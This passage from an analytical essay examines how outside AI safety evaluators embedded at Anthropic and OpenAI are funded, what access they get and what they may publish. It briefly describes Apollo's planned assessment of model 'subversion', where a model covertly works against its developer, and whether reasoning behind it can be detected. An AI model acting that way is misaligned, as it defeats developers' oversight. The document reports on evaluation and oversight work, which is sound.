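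Each company also said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for embedded evaluation, whereas Accenture calls it an investment in "AI safety", which could include much besides testing Claude. The $1 billion is not a fee for the evaluations, and neither description includes their price.

Accenture could easily afford to lose Anthropic as a client. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion on Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of that. But Faculty is only a small part of Accenture, and if embedded evaluation became most of Faculty's business, its managers could still worry about annoying Anthropic.

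Accenture's other work may be a bigger conflict of interest. The company helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and Anthropic sells AI to businesses. Accenture could lose consulting work if a report frightened companies away from Claude, whoever paid for it.

METR's team had started work at Anthropic by 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic fears that details of the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details,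 after internal approval, when they really matter.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, outside these categories, Anthropic's employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

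METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly challenge.
- At the highest level, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle level.

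SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. Accenture also has less access and weaker publication rights than METR for now, since Anthropic describes all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage.

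### What METR's team costs

METR still receives some in-kind support inside Anthropic. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend operationally on the company they assess, but a team that uses Anthropic's office, computers and internal tools depends on it to some extent. METR could replace the desks and laptops cheaply, but it couldn't buy a replacement for the internal tools.

METR's donors cover the much larger cost of the researchers' time. At a hypothetical $600,000 per employee, the six-person team would cost $3.6 million a year. Teams of the same size at five developers would cost $18 million a year, so the $71 million that METR raised in 2026 would cover them for almost four years. But the five teams would need 30 researchers, and METR's website listed only 27 technical staff in November, so METR would have to hire more.

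The six researchers also can't share their work with their colleagues. Clubic reports that even METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see it. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people at METR who can challenge the team's conclusions before publication.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give the four organizations "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

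The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, which is when a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

1. OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it when OpenAI's staff used them.
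4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo may examine only the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or when sharing it isn't technically feasible. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

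Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence that supports them. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it doesn't need the engineer's account. If it has no such records and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't tell readers about the missing week, but it can publish that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

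METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR chooses what to investigate in that run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but hadn't settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreements.

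Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI runs on its models after training, and it can't publish its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It also hopes to spend about eight weeks in early 2027 on a broader assessment, which will include how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

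Goodfire is closer to a supplier than an evaluator. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of such a sale could give a company's owners a much stronger reason to please a developer than any evaluation fee. METR is a nonprofit, so its founder couldn't profit from selling it in the same way.

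Press reports of the four agreements don't mention fees. Going by the evaluators' own policies, METR is taking no fee, Apollo is probably charging its usual market rate, and Transluce may or may not be charging. OpenAI is also giving Apollo and Transluce tools and computing power for their tests, which is in-kind support whether or not they charge a fee.

| Evaluator | Payer | Access | What the developer can keep from the public | Duration |
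|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR's so far | More than it can with METR | Not reported, though both companies plan five years of investment |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Employee-like, with three exceptions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Not reported |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | One chapter of a risk report | Anything, because Anthropic must approve publication | Not reported |
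| Apollo at OpenAI | Probably OpenAI, under Apollo's usual policy | Agreed models, periods and staff | Confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Four months |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Internal workings of models in training | Not reported | Not reported |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, under its usual policy | One large training run | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | Safety tests run after training | Results for models used only internally | Six weeks, with eight more planned |

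### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

OpenAI's agreements don't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she compared this to being an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She thought talking to staff was important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

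OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Those options help an evaluator that already knows what to ask, but one with access to Slack might also find problems it hadn't thought to ask about.

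The evaluators' narrow subjects may matter more than their lack of Slack access. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo, for example, could write an excellent report on subversion without learning that a manager had skipped a required safety test.

These agreements are still more useful than a short test just before release, because Apollo and METR will examine how OpenAI trains its models. thezvi welcomes them as a first step but criticises OpenAI for falling short of Altman's promise, which is a fair assessment.

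### Does refusing payment secure better terms?

Anthropic gives METR, which it doesn't pay, better publication terms than Accenture, which it pays. But nonprofit status clearly doesn't guarantee good terms, since SecureBio is also a nonprofit and gets the weakest terms Anthropic offers.

METR's experience is better evidence because METR was unpaid throughout. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the post. Less than four months later, METR was working inside Anthropic under an agreement that gave the company no veto.

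Apollo's agreement with OpenAI suggests the same thing. It lets Apollo publish its own conclusions and explain how redactions weaken them. If OpenAI is paying Apollo's usual fee, a paid evaluator has negotiated clearer publication rights than METR had at OpenAI in June.

The differences probably have more to do with the developer, the timing and the evaluator's record than with payment. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports when it received employee-like access, while Accenture had only just begun. Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR was also pressing its case publicly, and the day before Anthropic's announcement it proposed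 that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

METR's funding may still have helped it negotiate. If the talks with Anthropic had failed, METR would have lost a valuable opportunity but no income. An evaluator that needed a fee to pay its staff would find it harder to abandon the talks. Anthropic could also gain from METR's refusal of payment, because a favourable report is worth more to it from an unpaid evaluator than from a paid consultant. Both effects are plausible, but there are too few agreements to tell how large they were.

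### OpenAI's dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The three researchers later criticised OpenAI's November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, arguing that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

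OpenAI's explanation and the researchers' criticism could both be correct. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who share its secrets without permission and still be giving evaluators too little access. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and whether anyone at OpenAI had authorised it.

Fair or not, the dismissals will probably discourage some of OpenAI's remaining staff from talking to evaluators. METR had relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers during its investigation. Now an employee who knows about a failed safeguard has to consider whether they could be fired for mentioning it. If that employee isn't on Apollo's approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

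METR's donors can protect its researchers' salaries but not the OpenAI employees who talk to them. An evaluator funded by a government or a pooled fund would have the same problem.

### What evaluators want from funders

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, evaluators could accept fees but not payments that depend on their findings, and they shouldn't do other significant business with the companies that embed them. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture could therefore be acceptable, but a large consulting contract between the two would not be.

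The letter also calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, including through funding arrangements that leave them confident they will be paid even after an unflattering report. This protection would not cover the employees who inform them. The letter calls for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but these will be hard to have if staff fear dismissal.

The letter doesn't specify who should provide the money. A developer could provide it in advance. Suppose it agrees to pay an evaluator $6 million over three years. If it pays $500,000 a quarter and dislikes a report at the end of the first year, it can cancel and save $4 million. If it starts by putting the full $6 million into an account that someone else controls, it saves nothing by cancelling. But the developer would still have chosen the evaluator, and the evaluator would still want a new contract after the third year.

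The signatories want developers to embed more than one evaluator and let them report where they disagree. An evaluator that softened its findings to win a renewal would then risk being contradicted by another with the same access. The advice is sensible, although some signatories work for organisations that would benefit if developers took it. They include the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, who both signed in a personal capacity.

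### Pooled funds and government money

Anthropic says that in the long run it would rather have pooled funds or governments pay evaluators than pay them directly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Until then, it plans to use different arrangements for different evaluators.

If six developers each paid the $10 million to $50 million that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, a pooled fund would have $60 million to $300 million a year. That could support two to ten organisations that each spent $30 million. Even $60 million would make a large difference to a field this small.

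Because the fund would choose the evaluators, they would come to depend on the people running it. If developers appointed most of its board, they could steer money away from harsh evaluators without any one company taking the blame. The board would need independent members with fixed terms, and payments into the fund would have to be compulsory. Unlike the fund in Gujarat, one that paid evaluators but let each developer choose its own would remove only part of the developer's influence.

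METR would have to decide whether its rule allows such money. The money would originally come from developers, but they couldn't choose METR, withhold its share or ask for it back. The rule's main purpose is to prevent that kind of control, so METR could reasonably accept the money. But it would have to stop saying without qualification that it takes no funding from AI companies, because many readers would consider that misleading.

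If a government paid instead, it would normally choose the evaluators too, or do the work itself. It could also give evaluators a legal right to enter a company, which neither donors nor a voluntary fund can do. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

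Evaluators funded by a government would risk budget cuts like the one that hit Cochrane's British groups. They would also depend on politicians who may want their country's AI companies to succeed, so they could find it easier to criticise foreign developers than domestic ones. Multi-year budgets and legal protection for their findings would reduce this pressure, but a legislature could still repeal them.

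### Limits on client income and licences

Another approach is to keep developers' fees but limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one client. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, discusses the caps of 10% or 15% used in other fields. The developer would still choose and pay the evaluator, but the evaluator could afford to lose that client. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes Brundage's paper as the founding framework of AVERI, the institute he set up after leading policy research at OpenAI.

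A limit on the share of income an evaluator can get from each developer is hard to meet when there are few frontier developers. If there were six and the limit were 10%, an evaluator that worked for all six could earn at most 60% of its income from them and would have to find the other 40% elsewhere. If it worked for only two, it would have to find 80% elsewhere. Donations could fill the gap, but then the evaluator would depend mostly on donors.

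Accenture would easily meet the limit because its other clients pay it so much. A strict cap could favour large consulting companies over specialist evaluators, even though the large companies are more likely to have other business with developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business would be a useful addition to any cap.

Governments could also license private verifiers, an idea that Kalkar and colleagues examine. The government decides who is qualified, and in the usual version the developer chooses a verifier from the approved list and pays it. Verifiers then depend on the licensing body as well as their clients. If that body is willing to withdraw licences, a verifier could lose its licence for a dishonest report. But established verifiers might also lobby for entry requirements that keep out new competitors, and a small nonprofit might not have the resources for the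 paperwork.

Licensing would fit well with laws that make audits compulsory, such as the one that takes effect in Illinois in 2028. Under such a law, a developer can't avoid an audit, but it can still look for the most lenient verifier on the list, as factories in Gujarat could under the old rules.
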